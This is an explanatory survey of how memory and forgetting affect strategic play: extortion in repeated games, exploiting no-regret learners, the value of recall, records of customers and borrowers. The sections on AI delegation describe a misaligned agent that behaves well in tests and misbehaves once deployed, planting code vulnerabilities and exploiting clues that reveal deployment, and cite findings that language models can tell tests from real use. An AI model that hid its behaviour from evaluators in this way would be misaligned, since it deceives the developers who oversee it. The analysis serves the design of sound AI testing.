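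In the experiment, 32 students each played 500 rounds against this strategy, knowing that their opponent was a computer. They earned an average of 1.70 per round, while the program earned 2.94. Their cooperation rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Another 32 students played against a generous strategy, which earned only 2.26 while they earned 2.75. An earlier experiment by Hilbe and colleagues had found that generosity earned more than extortion, but those games lasted only 60 rounds, and the participants weren't told that their opponent was a program. Xu and colleagues suggest that people need more time to learn that cooperating earns them more, and that they care less about fairness when they know their opponent is a machine.

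An extortioner also depends on the other player's willingness to adapt. A player who would rather earn 1 than accept an unequal split can hold the extortioner to 1 as well. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) shows that in some other games the victim can even retaliate with extortion.

### Limits of Press and Dyson's result

The short-memory strategy in Press and Dyson's proof depends on the other player, because the averages q̄(s) come from play against one particular memory-one strategy and would usually differ against another. A single short-memory strategy therefore may not match a longer-memory strategy against several opponents.

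In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2019) took 152 random pairs of memory-one opponents and looked for the memory-one strategy with the highest average payoff against each pair. They then did the same for a strategy that also used the opponent's first two moves. The strategy with the longer memory never did worse and often did better. The extra information can help a player work out which of the two opponents it is facing.

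In a population, a strategy also has to do well against copies of itself. Two extortioners end up defecting forever and earn 1 each. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and found that extortion fails in all but very small populations. Generous strategies did best. They cooperate with each other and punish defection only mildly, so they earn less than an opponent who defects. The simulated populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as they would have by chance.

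The proof also requires the memory-one player to keep its strategy fixed. *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium in Learning* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) studies two players who both adjust their strategies gradually in games such as matching pennies. If neither remembers past rounds, their strategies circle around the equilibrium. If both remember one round, their strategies move away from it. If only one remembers, it learns to exploit the other, which then earns less whenever it departs from the equilibrium. Once play is close enough to the stable equilibria, it converges to them, and each player then earns what it would in the one-round game. The advantage of a longer memory can therefore be temporary when the other player adapts.

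### Steering a player that learns

A player that learns from past rounds is harder to exploit with a fixed trick, but the opponent can choose what the player learns. Many learning methods are "no-regret", meaning their average regret compared with the best single action shrinks towards zero. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask how much an opponent can gain from knowing that a player learns this way.

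The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the opponent could earn if it announced a randomised strategy and the player then chose its best reply. Under mild assumptions, the opponent can earn nearly this much per round against any no-regret learner. The opponent plays a strategy very close to the one it would have announced and waits for the learner to find the best reply.

An opponent who remembers can earn more against some learners, such as mean-based learners. These learners almost always choose an action that would have earned close to the highest total payoff so far if they had played it in every round. Several standard methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have done well. In the game below, adapted from Deng and colleagues, each cell gives the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

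| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent announced that it would play Bottom more than half the time, the learner would choose Middle. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500:

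1. During the first half, the learner plays Left almost throughout, and the opponent earns about 0. By round 500, the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right.
2. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round, so the learner abandons it after about 50 rounds.
3. Middle is now the best reply, but its total is still far below zero because of the first half. The learner plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 in each.

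The opponent finishes with about 900, or 0.9 per round. The learner earns about 0 and would not have earned more by playing any one of its three actions throughout, so it has no regret. Yet it would have earned 550 by playing Left in the first half and Middle in the second.

### Which learning rules resist

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent cannot beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting amount per round if the learner has low swap regret. This means the learner would have gained little by replacing any one of its actions with another every time it used that action, which is a stricter standard than ordinary no-regret. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have gained the learner 450, so a learner with low swap regret could not have played Right for so long. Standard techniques can turn an ordinary no-regret method into one with low swap regret.

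The same limit holds for every no-regret learner with only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret. It also holds in zero-sum games, where the Stackelberg value is the value of the one-round game. In both cases, the opponent may still make a total gain that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies such gains in zero-sum games. It uses the example of a goalkeeper who dives more often towards the side where a penalty taker has recently kicked. A kicker who knows the goalkeeper's learning rule can alternate between favouring left and right, and profit from the goalkeeper's delayed reactions. If the goalkeeper learns at a standard rate, the kicker's total gain over T kicks can grow like √T. Four times as many kicks then produce about twice the gain, so the advantage per kick shrinks towards zero.

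The kicker can keep this advantage even when the goalkeeper works from inaccurate records, which make his reactions harder to predict. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an opponent can still achieve gains of order √T when the learner's estimates contain random errors. The kicker does not need to see the errors, because she can use the goalkeeper's average response.

Outside zero-sum games, the opponent's main obstacle may be computation. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can always find a near-optimal plan against a mean-based learner. For some games, any such method must fall short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round, even if the opponent can randomise. In zero-sum games the problem is easy, because an opponent that plays its best reply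 to the learner's current strategy in every round comes within the learner's regret bound of the best possible total. The hardness result gives a learner only limited protection, since an opponent can profit from a plan that is far from the best, and the plan in the example above has only two steps.

### Learning against opponents who remember

Ordinary regret has another weakness when the opponent reacts to the learner. It compares actions against the moves the opponent actually made, assuming those moves would have been the same whatever the learner did. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more against a given move, so learners that minimise ordinary regret end up defecting. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which two such learners earn 0.2 each per round. Two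 players using tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, earn 0.6 each.

Liu and colleagues propose a measure of regret that accounts for the opponent's reactions. They prove that no learner can always keep this regret low unless the opponent forgets. An opponent with a perfect memory can punish an early move forever, and a learner that has to experiment may make that move before it knows the consequences.

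Limiting the opponent's memory to the last few rounds doesn't solve the problem, because a player's own moves can carry information forward. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. If the learner defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect in every round after that. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues assume that the influence of older events fades exponentially. For example, if their decay parameter is 1/2 and two histories agree on the last nine rounds, the opponent's probability of choosing any given move can differ by at most about 0.1% between them.

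A learner might also protect itself by forgetting. If the learner in the 1,000-round example counted only the last 100 rounds, it would play Right for about 40 rounds after the switch to Bottom and then change to Middle. The opponent would gain only about 80 before the learner caught up, instead of 900. But by forgetting, the learner can lose its general guarantee of low regret, which may expose it to other losses. *Better-Reply Dynamics with Bounded Recall* considers a common family of simple learning rules, some of which guarantee low regret for a learner with a perfect memory. With bounded recall, every rule in the family may fail to guarantee low regret, however many rounds the learner remembers.

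## When more memory helps a player and when it hurts

A longer memory gives a player more strategies to choose from. If the player faces only chance and follows the best available plan, extra memory can't hurt, because the player can always ignore it. When there are other players, extra memory can leave the player worse off, because the others may act differently once they know what the player remembers.

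### The value of recall

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* measures the cost of forgetting by comparing a game with its coarsest perfect-recall refinement, which gives the player back everything it once knew and nothing else. The value of recall is

(payoff in the refined game) / (payoff in the original game).

The analyst must calculate both payoffs under the same standard of good play. If several outcomes meet that standard, they must also state whether the ratio compares the best or the worst of those outcomes.

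In the paper's one-player example, a fair coin lands out of the player's sight, and the player goes left or right. On heads, going left leads to a second choice, and going right there earns 3. On tails there is only one choice, and going right earns 1. Everything else earns 0. At the second choice, the player has forgotten that it already made one, so all three decision nodes belong to one infoset. If it goes left with probability p, its expected payoff is

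U = ½ · 3p(1 − p) + ½(1 − p) = (1 − p)(1 + 3p)/2.

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 2/3.

With its memory restored, the player still doesn't know how the coin fell, but it can tell its first choice from its second. It goes left and then right, which earns 3 on heads and 0 on tails, or 3/2 on average. The value of recall is therefore (3/2)/(2/3) = 9/4.

A player who could also see the coin would earn 2, three times the forgetful payoff. This comparison overstates the value of memory, because the player never knew how the coin fell and so could not have forgotten it. In the earlier safety-testing example, restoring the agent's memory raises its payoff from about 2.43 to 6.76, so the value of recall, the ratio of the two, is about 2.8.

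The ratio depends on how the modeller draws the tree. Suppose the modeller adds a node before each choice where the player knows its exact position but has only one action. This doesn't change how the player can play, but the player now briefly knows how the coin fell and then forgets it. The refinement restores that knowledge, so the value of recall rises from 9/4 to 3.

### How much forgetting can cost

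For a single player who follows the best plan, forgetting can lower the payoff only if the game has absentmindedness or a chance move. Without either, the value of recall is 1.

Absentmindedness alone can make the gain from memory very large. Suppose a player must press left five times and then right five times to earn a payoff of 1, and its memory resets after every press. It can do no better than toss a coin for each press, which succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, whereas a player that remembers its presses can succeed every time.

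The general bound depends on how reliably an absentminded player can reach a given ending. Suppose the path to that ending passes through one infoset four times, going left three times and right once. The player does best to go left with probability 3/4, which gives a (3/4)³ × 1/4, or about 0.105, chance of making the right choices. The ending's absentmindedness coefficient, α, is the product of these probabilities over all the infosets that the path visits more than once. In a game without chance moves, the value of recall is at most 1/α, where α is the coefficient of the ending with the highest payoff.

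Chance moves matter because the player may forget their outcomes. Suppose a player sees one of n symbols and must name it twice, but forgets it after the first time. The player succeeds with probability 1/n rather than 1, so the value of recall is n. In general, a player without absentmindedness can prepare for one particular series of chance outcomes and give up on the rest. The value of recall is therefore at most β, a branching factor that equals the number of outcomes for a single chance move and 4 for two coin tosses in a row.

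When both causes are present, the value of recall is at most the largest β divided by the smallest α. In the one-player example above, this gives 2/(1/4) = 8, well above the actual 9/4. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every set of payoffs on the same tree.

A player that settles for an equilibrium can do worse after regaining its memory. Suppose a player presses left or right twice, where left-left earns 1, right-left earns 0.01 and anything else earns 0. If the player forgets its first press, it always does best to press left second, and therefore also first. If it remembers, there is another equilibrium in which it presses right and then left, but plans to press right if its first press is left. This earns 0.01. Changing only the first press would earn 0, and changing only the plan for what follows a left press has no effect, because the player never gets there. The paper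 rules out such equilibria by requiring sensible plans even at infosets the player would reach only by mistake. Full recall then can't hurt a lone player, though restoring only part of its memory still can.

### Choosing which memories to restore

Computing the value of recall is NP-hard, even with one player. In that case, the value is the ratio of the player's best payoff with its memory restored to its best payoff without it. The first payoff is easy to compute, so a fast method for computing the ratio would also give the second, which is hard to find.

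A designer who can restore only some of a player's memories might want to know which to restore first. *The Value of Recall* treats this as splitting infosets a fixed number of times to raise the best payoff as much as possible. There are so many ways to split that this is NP-hard even for someone who can instantly look up the best payoff of any one-player game. The proof uses the puzzle of covering a set of items with triples from a given list. In the corresponding game, chance draws an item and the player has to name a triple that contains it. With nine items and three infosets, the player can give only three different answers, so it can always succeed only if three of the triples cover all nine items. Finding the best way to divide the items among the infosets therefore means solving the puzzle.

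### The investment bot

The same paper describes a game in which restoring one player's memory hurts both players. A customer with a little money can try an investment bot or leave. The bot first runs a free trial, and if it behaves honestly, it gets access to her money. It can then invest the money honestly or steal it. The published payoffs include a small number ε, which is set to 0.1 here.

| What happens | Bot's payoff | Customer's payoff |
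|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves at once | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bot cheats in the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bot is honest both times | 2 | 1 |
| Bot is honest in the trial, then cheats | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the bot can't tell the trial from the real account, and is honest with probability p each time. If the customer stays, the bot earns

2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p²,

which keeps rising until p = 1. Cheating would earn the bot one extra unit in the real account but cost it two in the trial, so it is always honest. The customer stays, and the two earn 2 and 1.

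A bot that remembers the trial would be honest during it and cheat afterward. The customer expects this and leaves, so the bot earns 0 and she earns 0.1. The value of recall is 0. The bot can't fix this by promising to ignore its memory, because once it has the money, using that memory earns it 3 instead of 2.

Forgetting keeps the bot fully honest only if cheating is not too profitable. Suppose keeping the money earned the bot S instead of 3. The bot would still always be honest for any S up to 4, which is twice what it earns by being honest. At S = 6, it would be honest only three quarters of the time.

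### Why the other side must know

The bot gains from forgetting only because the customer believes it forgets. If she thinks it remembers, she leaves, even if it has forgotten everything. If she trusts it while its owner secretly keeps a log, the bot earns 3 and she loses her money. The owner therefore has a reason to promise forgetfulness and break the promise, so the customer has a reason to doubt it. Sellers and lenders who say they discard customer records face the same doubt. To gain from forgetting, the bot must also have no other clue to the stage of the game, such as the size of the account.

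Schlegel and Sun use an example about extortion to show why forgetting must be visible. A gang threatens a different business every day. The owners suspect that the gang may be reckless and would kill anyone who offers too little, so even a rational gang kills after low offers to frighten the others into paying more. A single owner who forgets the gang's past gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the other owners. But if all the owners take the memory pill together at a meeting the gang attends, killing no longer builds a reputation. There is then an equilibrium in which the owners offer little and the gang accepts.

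The pill can also help one bargainer at the other's expense. In a second example, a buyer offers $4,000 for a rug priced at $10,000, and each side waits for the other to give in. The buyer takes the pill in front of the seller and no longer knows how long they have been haggling. In the equilibrium Schlegel and Sun construct, the buyer never raises the offer and the seller concedes. This ends the wasteful wait, but unlike in the investment game, only the buyer gets a better price.

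### Tests that an agent cannot recognise

The free trial works as a test of the bot. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a developer who can run many such tests on an AI agent before deploying it. The agent may be aligned, meaning it wants what the developer wants, or misaligned. Once deployed, a misaligned agent earns R for behaving badly and −1 for behaving well. It earns nothing from the tests, or if the developer doesn't deploy it.

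If the agent knows when it is in a test, a misaligned one behaves well until deployment, and the tests reveal nothing. Suppose instead that, as in the earlier safety-testing example, the tests and the deployment form one infoset, so the agent behaves well with the same probability p throughout. If the developer deploys it only after it passes all N tests, a misaligned agent expects

U = p^N · [R(1 − p) − p] = R·p^N − (R + 1)·p^(N+1).

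The derivative is

p^(N−1) · [NR − (N + 1)(R + 1)p],

which is positive for small p and negative for large p. The agent's best probability of good behaviour is therefore

p = NR/((N + 1)(R + 1)).

For R = 1 this is N/(2(N + 1)), which is 1/4 with one test and approaches 1/2 as the number of tests grows. An agent that behaved well more than half the time would lose by being deployed. The table also gives results for R = 9, where the limit is 9/10.

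| Tests | Good behaviour, R = 1 | Passes every test, R = 1 | Good behaviour, R = 9 | Passes every test, R = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 82% | 13% |

More tests make a misaligned agent more careful, but they also give it more chances to fail. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger, so each additional test makes the agent less likely to get through.

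Suppose the developer gains 1 if the deployed agent behaves well and loses 1 if it behaves badly. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent is misaligned with R = 1. Without useful tests, she would lose 0.2 on average by deploying, so she wouldn't deploy. If she runs five tests that the agent can't recognise, an aligned agent always passes and a misaligned one almost never does. Her expected payoff rises to about 0.4, and an agent that passes has less than a 2% chance of being misaligned.

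The investment bot is easier to control because it would rather be deployed and behave well than not be deployed. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests guarantee good behaviour from such agents. If the payoff from bad behaviour is at most twice the payoff from good behaviour, one test is enough, which agrees with the limit of 4 in the bot's game.

### Could the agent keep its memory?

A developer could also create uncertainty by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose she picks a number from 0 to 100, each equally likely, and deploys the agent once it has passed that many. With R = 1, a misaligned agent that remembers everything does best by misbehaving immediately, and the developer catches it unless she picked 0.

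But she must then be willing to deploy an agent that she hasn't tested. If she thinks it is probably misaligned, she will want to break her rule, and an agent that expects this knows that the first round is a test. Chen and colleagues prove that if the developer can't commit to her rule in advance, and there is an upper limit on the number of tests, then in equilibrium she does no better by testing an agent with perfect recall than by relying on her initial opinion of it. With a forgetful agent, she deploys only after seeing it pass, which she has good reason to do even without a commitment.

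Commitment still matters if the developer uses the tests to give misaligned agents a reason to behave well. If R = 9, a misaligned agent can be willing to behave well almost 90% of the time, which may make it worth deploying. The developer could run many tests and deploy any agent that behaves well in at least slightly less than 90% of them, and a misaligned agent would aim just above that cutoff. But if she expected it to behave that well, she would want to deploy it whatever the tests found, so it would have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, she can't expect to do better than if she identified the aligned agents perfectly and deployed only those.

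### What weakens the tests

The near-perfect detection in the table depends on a misaligned agent losing something when it behaves well in deployment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding assistant that a company tests 1,000 times before it is used 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant gets a payoff of 1 each time it writes insecure code in deployment and 0 for secure code. Its best plan is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it plants about ten vulnerabilities in deployment. If the company had assumed a fixed error rate of 1%, it would have put the chance of passing at less than 1 in 20,000.

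Adding tests can't push the chance of passing below about 37% in this example, because the assistant responds by cheating less often. But more tests do reduce the damage. With 10,000 tests, an assistant that passed would plant about one vulnerability.

An agent may also pick up clues about whether it is in a test or in deployment. Chen and colleagues show that unreliable clues slow detection without preventing it. Suppose R = 1 and the agent gets a clue in each round that is right 80% of the time. With 20 tests, under their formula, a misaligned agent behaves well whenever the clue points to a test, and one time in six when it points to deployment. It has a 2.6% chance of passing all 20 tests, compared with less than one in a million without clues. This chance still approaches zero as the number of tests grows, provided every clue the agent could see in deployment also turns up regularly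 in tests.

A clue that appears only in deployment is much more damaging. Suppose R = 1, tests contain no clue that they are tests, and 60% of deployments contain a clue that they are real. A misaligned agent can behave well unless it sees the clue. With four or more tests, this is its best plan, so it passes every test and misbehaves in 60% of deployments, however many tests the developer adds. For R = 1, testing fails in this way once more than half of deployments contain the clue. The more the agent gains from misbehaving, the lower this threshold is.

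Current language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked them to identify which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each company's family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

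These scores don't show which kind of clue the models rely on. A score of 0.89 could come from many weak hints, which more tests can overcome, or from a few features found only in real use, which more tests can't overcome. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) treats recognising a test and acting differently because of it as separate abilities, and cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models which say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would.

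The developer must also be able to recognise bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues add an action that serves a misaligned agent's goals but looks harmless to the evaluator. The agent then never has a reason to be honest, because it can do hidden damage at no risk. The developer may also reject aligned agents that make mistakes. If an aligned agent fails 1% of tests by accident, a rule that requires 100 passes out of 100 rejects it 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method is better suited to tasks that are easy to simulate and check, such as proving a mathematical conjecture, than to long projects in the real world.

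### Inspecting a secret and then forgetting it

Forgetting can also make it possible to sell information. A buyer wants to examine a secret before paying for it, but once he has examined it, he no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this disclosure problem.

Suppose a seller claims to know which of 1,000 settings makes a factory's machines run more cheaply. A genuine secret is worth 10 to the buyer, but half of these offers are worthless, and owners of genuine secrets won't sell for less than 6. A buyer who can't inspect the secret will pay at most 5, so the genuine sellers leave and only worthless offers remain. Patents and non-disclosure agreements can help, but a patent makes the secret public, and a non-disclosure agreement is expensive to monitor and enforce.

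Schlegel and Sun's solution lets the buyer inspect the secret and then forget it:

1. The buyer pays the price, say 8, to an intermediary.
2. The buyer inspects the secret.
3. If he wants it, he keeps it and the seller gets the money.
4. If he doesn't, he provably forgets it and gets his money back.

In the game tree, forgetting merges the infosets that the buyer would otherwise reach after rejecting different secrets. He can no longer reject a useful setting and then use it for free, so he pays for a genuine secret and gains 2. A seller whose minimum price was 6 also gains 2. If the buyer had to remember what he saw, the seller would refuse to show it, and no trade would happen.

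The buyer's decision to reject the secret can still reveal a little about it. He could plan to reject it only if it is setting 500. After getting his refund, he would know that the setting is 500, although he has forgotten seeing it. This trick rarely works with 1,000 equally likely settings, but it would work half the time with two. The scheme therefore protects a detailed secret better than the answer to a yes-or-no question.

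Schlegel and Sun propose making the forgetting provable by having an AI agent inspect the secret for the buyer inside the protected hardware described earlier. The agent would have to release only its decision and delete the secret after a rejection. This is already practical for language models, since the protection on one recent type of AI chip slows them by no more than 7%.

The agent must also run only once for each secret. A buyer who could secretly restart it with the same secret and a new instruction would get another yes-or-no answer each time, and ten answers are enough to identify one setting out of 1,000. Schlegel and Sun point to one-time programs, which run once and then destroy their secrets. The hardware can still leak secrets, because researchers have extracted protected data by timing operations and tracking which parts of memory a program uses. Some techniques hide the pattern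 of memory use, but a seller with a very valuable secret would still have to trust that there are no other leaks.

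## Whether to keep records of strategic users

A shop, lender or AI assistant that deals with the same people repeatedly can treat them according to what they did before. Strategic users expect this and change their behaviour to get better treatment later. Economists have studied the problem mainly through prices and loans. They find that keeping records can lose a business money when it gives customers a reason to hide what they want, but can also protect the business by discouraging cheating.

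### A two-period sale

Suppose a seller offers each customer one unit of a good in each of two periods, and producing it costs nothing. Half the customers value a unit at 10 and half at 4, but the seller can't tell them apart. Nobody discounts the future, and customers buy if the price is no higher than their value. Revenue in this illustrative example is per customer over both periods.

A seller without records has to charge everyone the same price. In each period, a price of 10 sells to half the customers and earns 5, while a price of 4 sells to everyone and earns 4. The seller therefore charges 10 in both periods and earns 10 in total. Customers gain nothing by refusing, because the seller won't know later who refused.

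Now suppose the seller keeps records and the customers are naive, meaning they look only at today's price. The seller charges 10 in the first period and earns 5 from the high-value customers. In the second period, it charges them 10 again and earns another 5, then offers 4 to everyone who refused and earns 2. Its total is 12.

Strategic customers see that buying at 10 marks them as people who will pay 10. The seller's revenue then depends on its first price:

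1. If the first price is 10, the high-value customers won't all accept. If they did, the seller would offer 4 to anyone who had refused, so a high-value customer could gain 6 by refusing.
2. Suppose a share r of them refuse. In the second period, the seller can earn 10 · r/2 from those who refused by charging 10, or 4 · (1 + r)/2 by charging 4. Once r reaches 2/3, it has no reason to cut the price, and more customers have no reason to hold back. The seller earns 10 × 1/6 in the first period and 5 in the second, or about 6.67 in total.
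3. A first price between 4 and 10 is no better. Two thirds of the high-value customers still refuse, and the others pay less.
4. If the first price is 4, everyone buys. A high-value customer who refused would give up 6 now to gain at most 6 later. The seller learns nothing, charges 10 in the second period, and earns 4 + 5 = 9.

| Seller and customers | First price | Second price | Revenue | Gain of each high-value customer |
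|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps records, naive customers | 10 | 10 or 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Discards records | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Keeps records, strategic customers | 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

A seller that faces strategic customers therefore does better without records. The customers do worse, because the seller no longer has to start with a low price.

Like the owner of the investment bot, the seller would be tempted to break a promise to forget. If customers believed the promise, the seller could earn 12 by secretly recording who refused a price of 10. *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information* (Taylor, 2004) describes the case of Toysmart, an online retailer that had promised never to share its customers' information. When Toysmart went bankrupt in 2000, its creditors saw the customer list as one of its most valuable assets, and only a legal challenge by the US Federal Trade Commission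 stopped the list from being sold.

### How the original models differ

In the example, the seller can't commit to its second price in advance. In *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, Acquisti and Varian (2005) study a seller that can. It could announce a plan in which high-value customers buy twice for 14 in total and low-value customers buy once for 4. This also earns 9, halfway between the 10 from always charging 10 and the 8 from always charging 4. The plan's profit is halfway between those of the two fixed prices for any two values and any mix of customers, so it can never beat the better fixed price. A seller that can commit loses nothing by keeping records, though they don't raise its profit in this simple model.

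Taylor's model is closer to the example because its firms cannot commit to future behavior. One firm sells to customers and can then sell a second firm the list of who bought. A customer who values the first firm's good highly will probably value the second firm's good highly too. If customers are naive, the first firm may charge a high price just to make the list more informative, even if it loses sales. If customers expect the list to be sold, enough of them decline to buy that the list becomes worthless, and the first firm would prefer to be bound by a promise of confidentiality.

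Taylor also finds that records don't always help strategic customers. If the high-value customers in the example valued the good at 20 instead of 10, the seller would charge 20 in both periods, even though a quarter of them would refuse the first time. It would earn 17.5, compared with 20 without records, and no customer would gain. If only 30% of customers valued the good at 10 and the rest at 4, the seller would charge 4 in both periods with or without records.

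The loss doesn't depend on there being only two kinds of customer. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005) analyzes a two-period sale in which customers' values for the product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With almost no discounting, its formulas give the seller 0.45 with records and 0.5 without, again a loss of 10%.

In Hart and Tirole's *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), a seller with records charges the low price until close to the end if the relationship can last for many periods and customers care enough about the future. A customer who accepts a higher price gains less than 6 once and then pays 10 forever, while one who refuses can hope to gain 6 in nearly every later period. A seller that charged 4 nine times and then 10 would earn 41, compared with 50 for charging 10 every time. Liang's lecture note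 on the paper explains that, in the model, a seller who rents out a good period by period earns as much as one who can commit to prices when buyers are anonymous, but earns less when it can identify them.

A long-term contract can recover part of this loss by fixing later prices, so that a customer can reveal a high value without paying 10 from then on. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas note that such a contract makes no difference if the relationship lasts only two periods.

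### Naive customers and useful memories

Records can pay if enough customers are naive. Suppose a share m of the customers in the example are naive, and the seller charges 10 first and then 4 to anyone who refused. Naive high-value customers pay 10 twice, and everyone else waits and buys once at 4. The seller earns

20 · m/2 + 4 · (1 − m/2) = 4 + 8m,

which is more than 10 only if m is above 75%. Acquisti and Varian point out that apparent naivety may just mean that hiding is too much trouble, and that a seller can design its systems to make hiding harder.

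*Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships* (Buehler, Epper and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which students played buyers and sellers in a version of Hart and Tirole's model with up to ten periods. When sellers rented out a good and could change the price each period, only 39% of high-value buyers strategically refused offers that would have revealed their value. After a buyer accepted, 90% of sellers raised their price. If 39% of high-value buyers in the two-period example were strategic and the other 61% were naive, the plan above would earn about 8.9, still less than the 10 from discarding records. But the experiment had different payoffs and a different length, so it doesn't show that its sellers would have earned more without records.

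Records can also pay when customers benefit from them. Suppose a seller can use a customer's first purchase to provide a better service the second time, such as faster checkout or personal recommendations. Half the customers value the first purchase at 10 and the improved second one at 16. The other half value them at 6 and 7. Selling twice to the first group only, or twice to everyone, earns 13. Acquisti and Varian's formula gives 14 for a plan that uses the record:

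- New customers pay 10.
- Customers who bought the first time pay 12 for the improved service.
- Customers who refused the first time pay 6 for the basic service.

The first group gains 4 from buying twice, and would also gain 4 by refusing and then buying at 6, so they have no reason to refuse. The other group buys once, at 6. The plan works only because the group that pays more also gains more from the service. An AI assistant that remembers preferences could likewise persuade users to reveal theirs, if the personal service was worth at least as much to them as what they lost by being known.

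### Records that deter cheating

The seller uses its record against people who accepted its offer, whereas a lender uses records against people who cheated it, so forgetting has the opposite effect in lending.

Suppose a borrower gains 2 from a loan if she repays it and 5 if she keeps the money. The lender gains 1 if she repays and loses 4 if she doesn't. A lender that forgets defaults will treat her the same way next time whether or not she repays, so she gains 3 more by keeping the money. She can do this repeatedly, like the opponent who could repeat a refused request because the other player kept no count. The lender then loses 4 on every loan or stops lending.

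If a default shut her out of credit for two periods, she would lose two loans worth 2 each. That is more than the 3 she gains by defaulting, so she would repay. Shutting her out for one period would not deter her, because she would lose only 2.

A single lender who expects to deal with the borrower for years could enforce this rule. Enforcement is harder when she meets a different lender each time, because each lender cares only about its own loan. *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) shows that a record with a time limit can then fail because it is too exact.

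Suppose lenders can see exactly what a borrower did in the last two periods, and some borrowers default by accident. A borrower who defaulted two periods ago will have a clean record next time if she repays now, so she has as much reason to repay as someone who never defaulted. A lender therefore gains by lending to her. But this shortens the punishment to one period, and a borrower loses only 2 from it. Borrowers with clean records then gain by defaulting, and lending collapses. A longer record doesn't help, because lenders have the same reason to forgive the last period of the punishment, then the one before it, and so on.

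Now suppose lenders learn only whether a borrower defaulted at any time in the last two periods. Half the borrowers with a bad record defaulted one period ago. If one of them got a loan and kept it, she would be shut out for only one period longer than she already expected, so she would default again. The other half would repay. A lender can't tell them apart and would expect to make

½ × 1 − ½ × 4 = −1.5

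on a loan to one of them. It therefore refuses, which keeps the punishment at two periods, and borrowers with clean records repay. Each lender knows less, but they can all lend.

A coarse record doesn't always work this well. If loans are very profitable, lenders may be tempted to lend to someone with a bad record. Bhaskar and Thomas find that disciplining the lenders can then require a longer exclusion than disciplining the borrowers. They also describe an odd but effective rule that treats people with several defaults the same as people with none. Anyone with a single default then has a strong reason to default again, so lenders avoid them.

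### Erasing past defaults

Bhaskar and Thomas report that 90% of the 113 countries with credit bureaus limit how long bad news about borrowers, such as a default, can be reported. In the United States, the limit for a bankruptcy is seven or ten years, depending on its type. The information does seem to disappear, since people's credit scores and access to credit rise sharply when the bankruptcy leaves their record.

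Elul and Gottardi (2015), in *Bankruptcy*, analyse these laws in a model where borrowers differ in riskiness and choose how carefully to run their projects. In a 2007 version of the paper, they explain that the prospect of having a default erased weakens a borrower's incentive to be careful, because failure will have milder consequences. Once a default has happened, forgetting it is generally good, since a borrower with a fresh start has a reputation worth protecting. They conclude that the best law erases some defaults if borrowers are patient enough and carelessness isn't too wasteful.

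Elul and Gottardi also find that the government must enforce such a law, because no lender would agree to forget. Each lender can always use the information to avoid a bad risk, even if lenders and borrowers together would be better off without it. The seller in the two-period example, however, would like to forget but may be unable to prove that it has.

It is still unclear how long a record should last. In a research summary, the American Economic Association cites Swedish evidence that erasing records of defaults after only a couple of years could be best, but says economists need more data to judge the ten-year limit in the United States.

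### Limiting each person's influence

A system can limit how much any one person's data affects its decisions, instead of keeping or deleting the person's record. Differential privacy is a mathematical way to do this. A randomised system is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.

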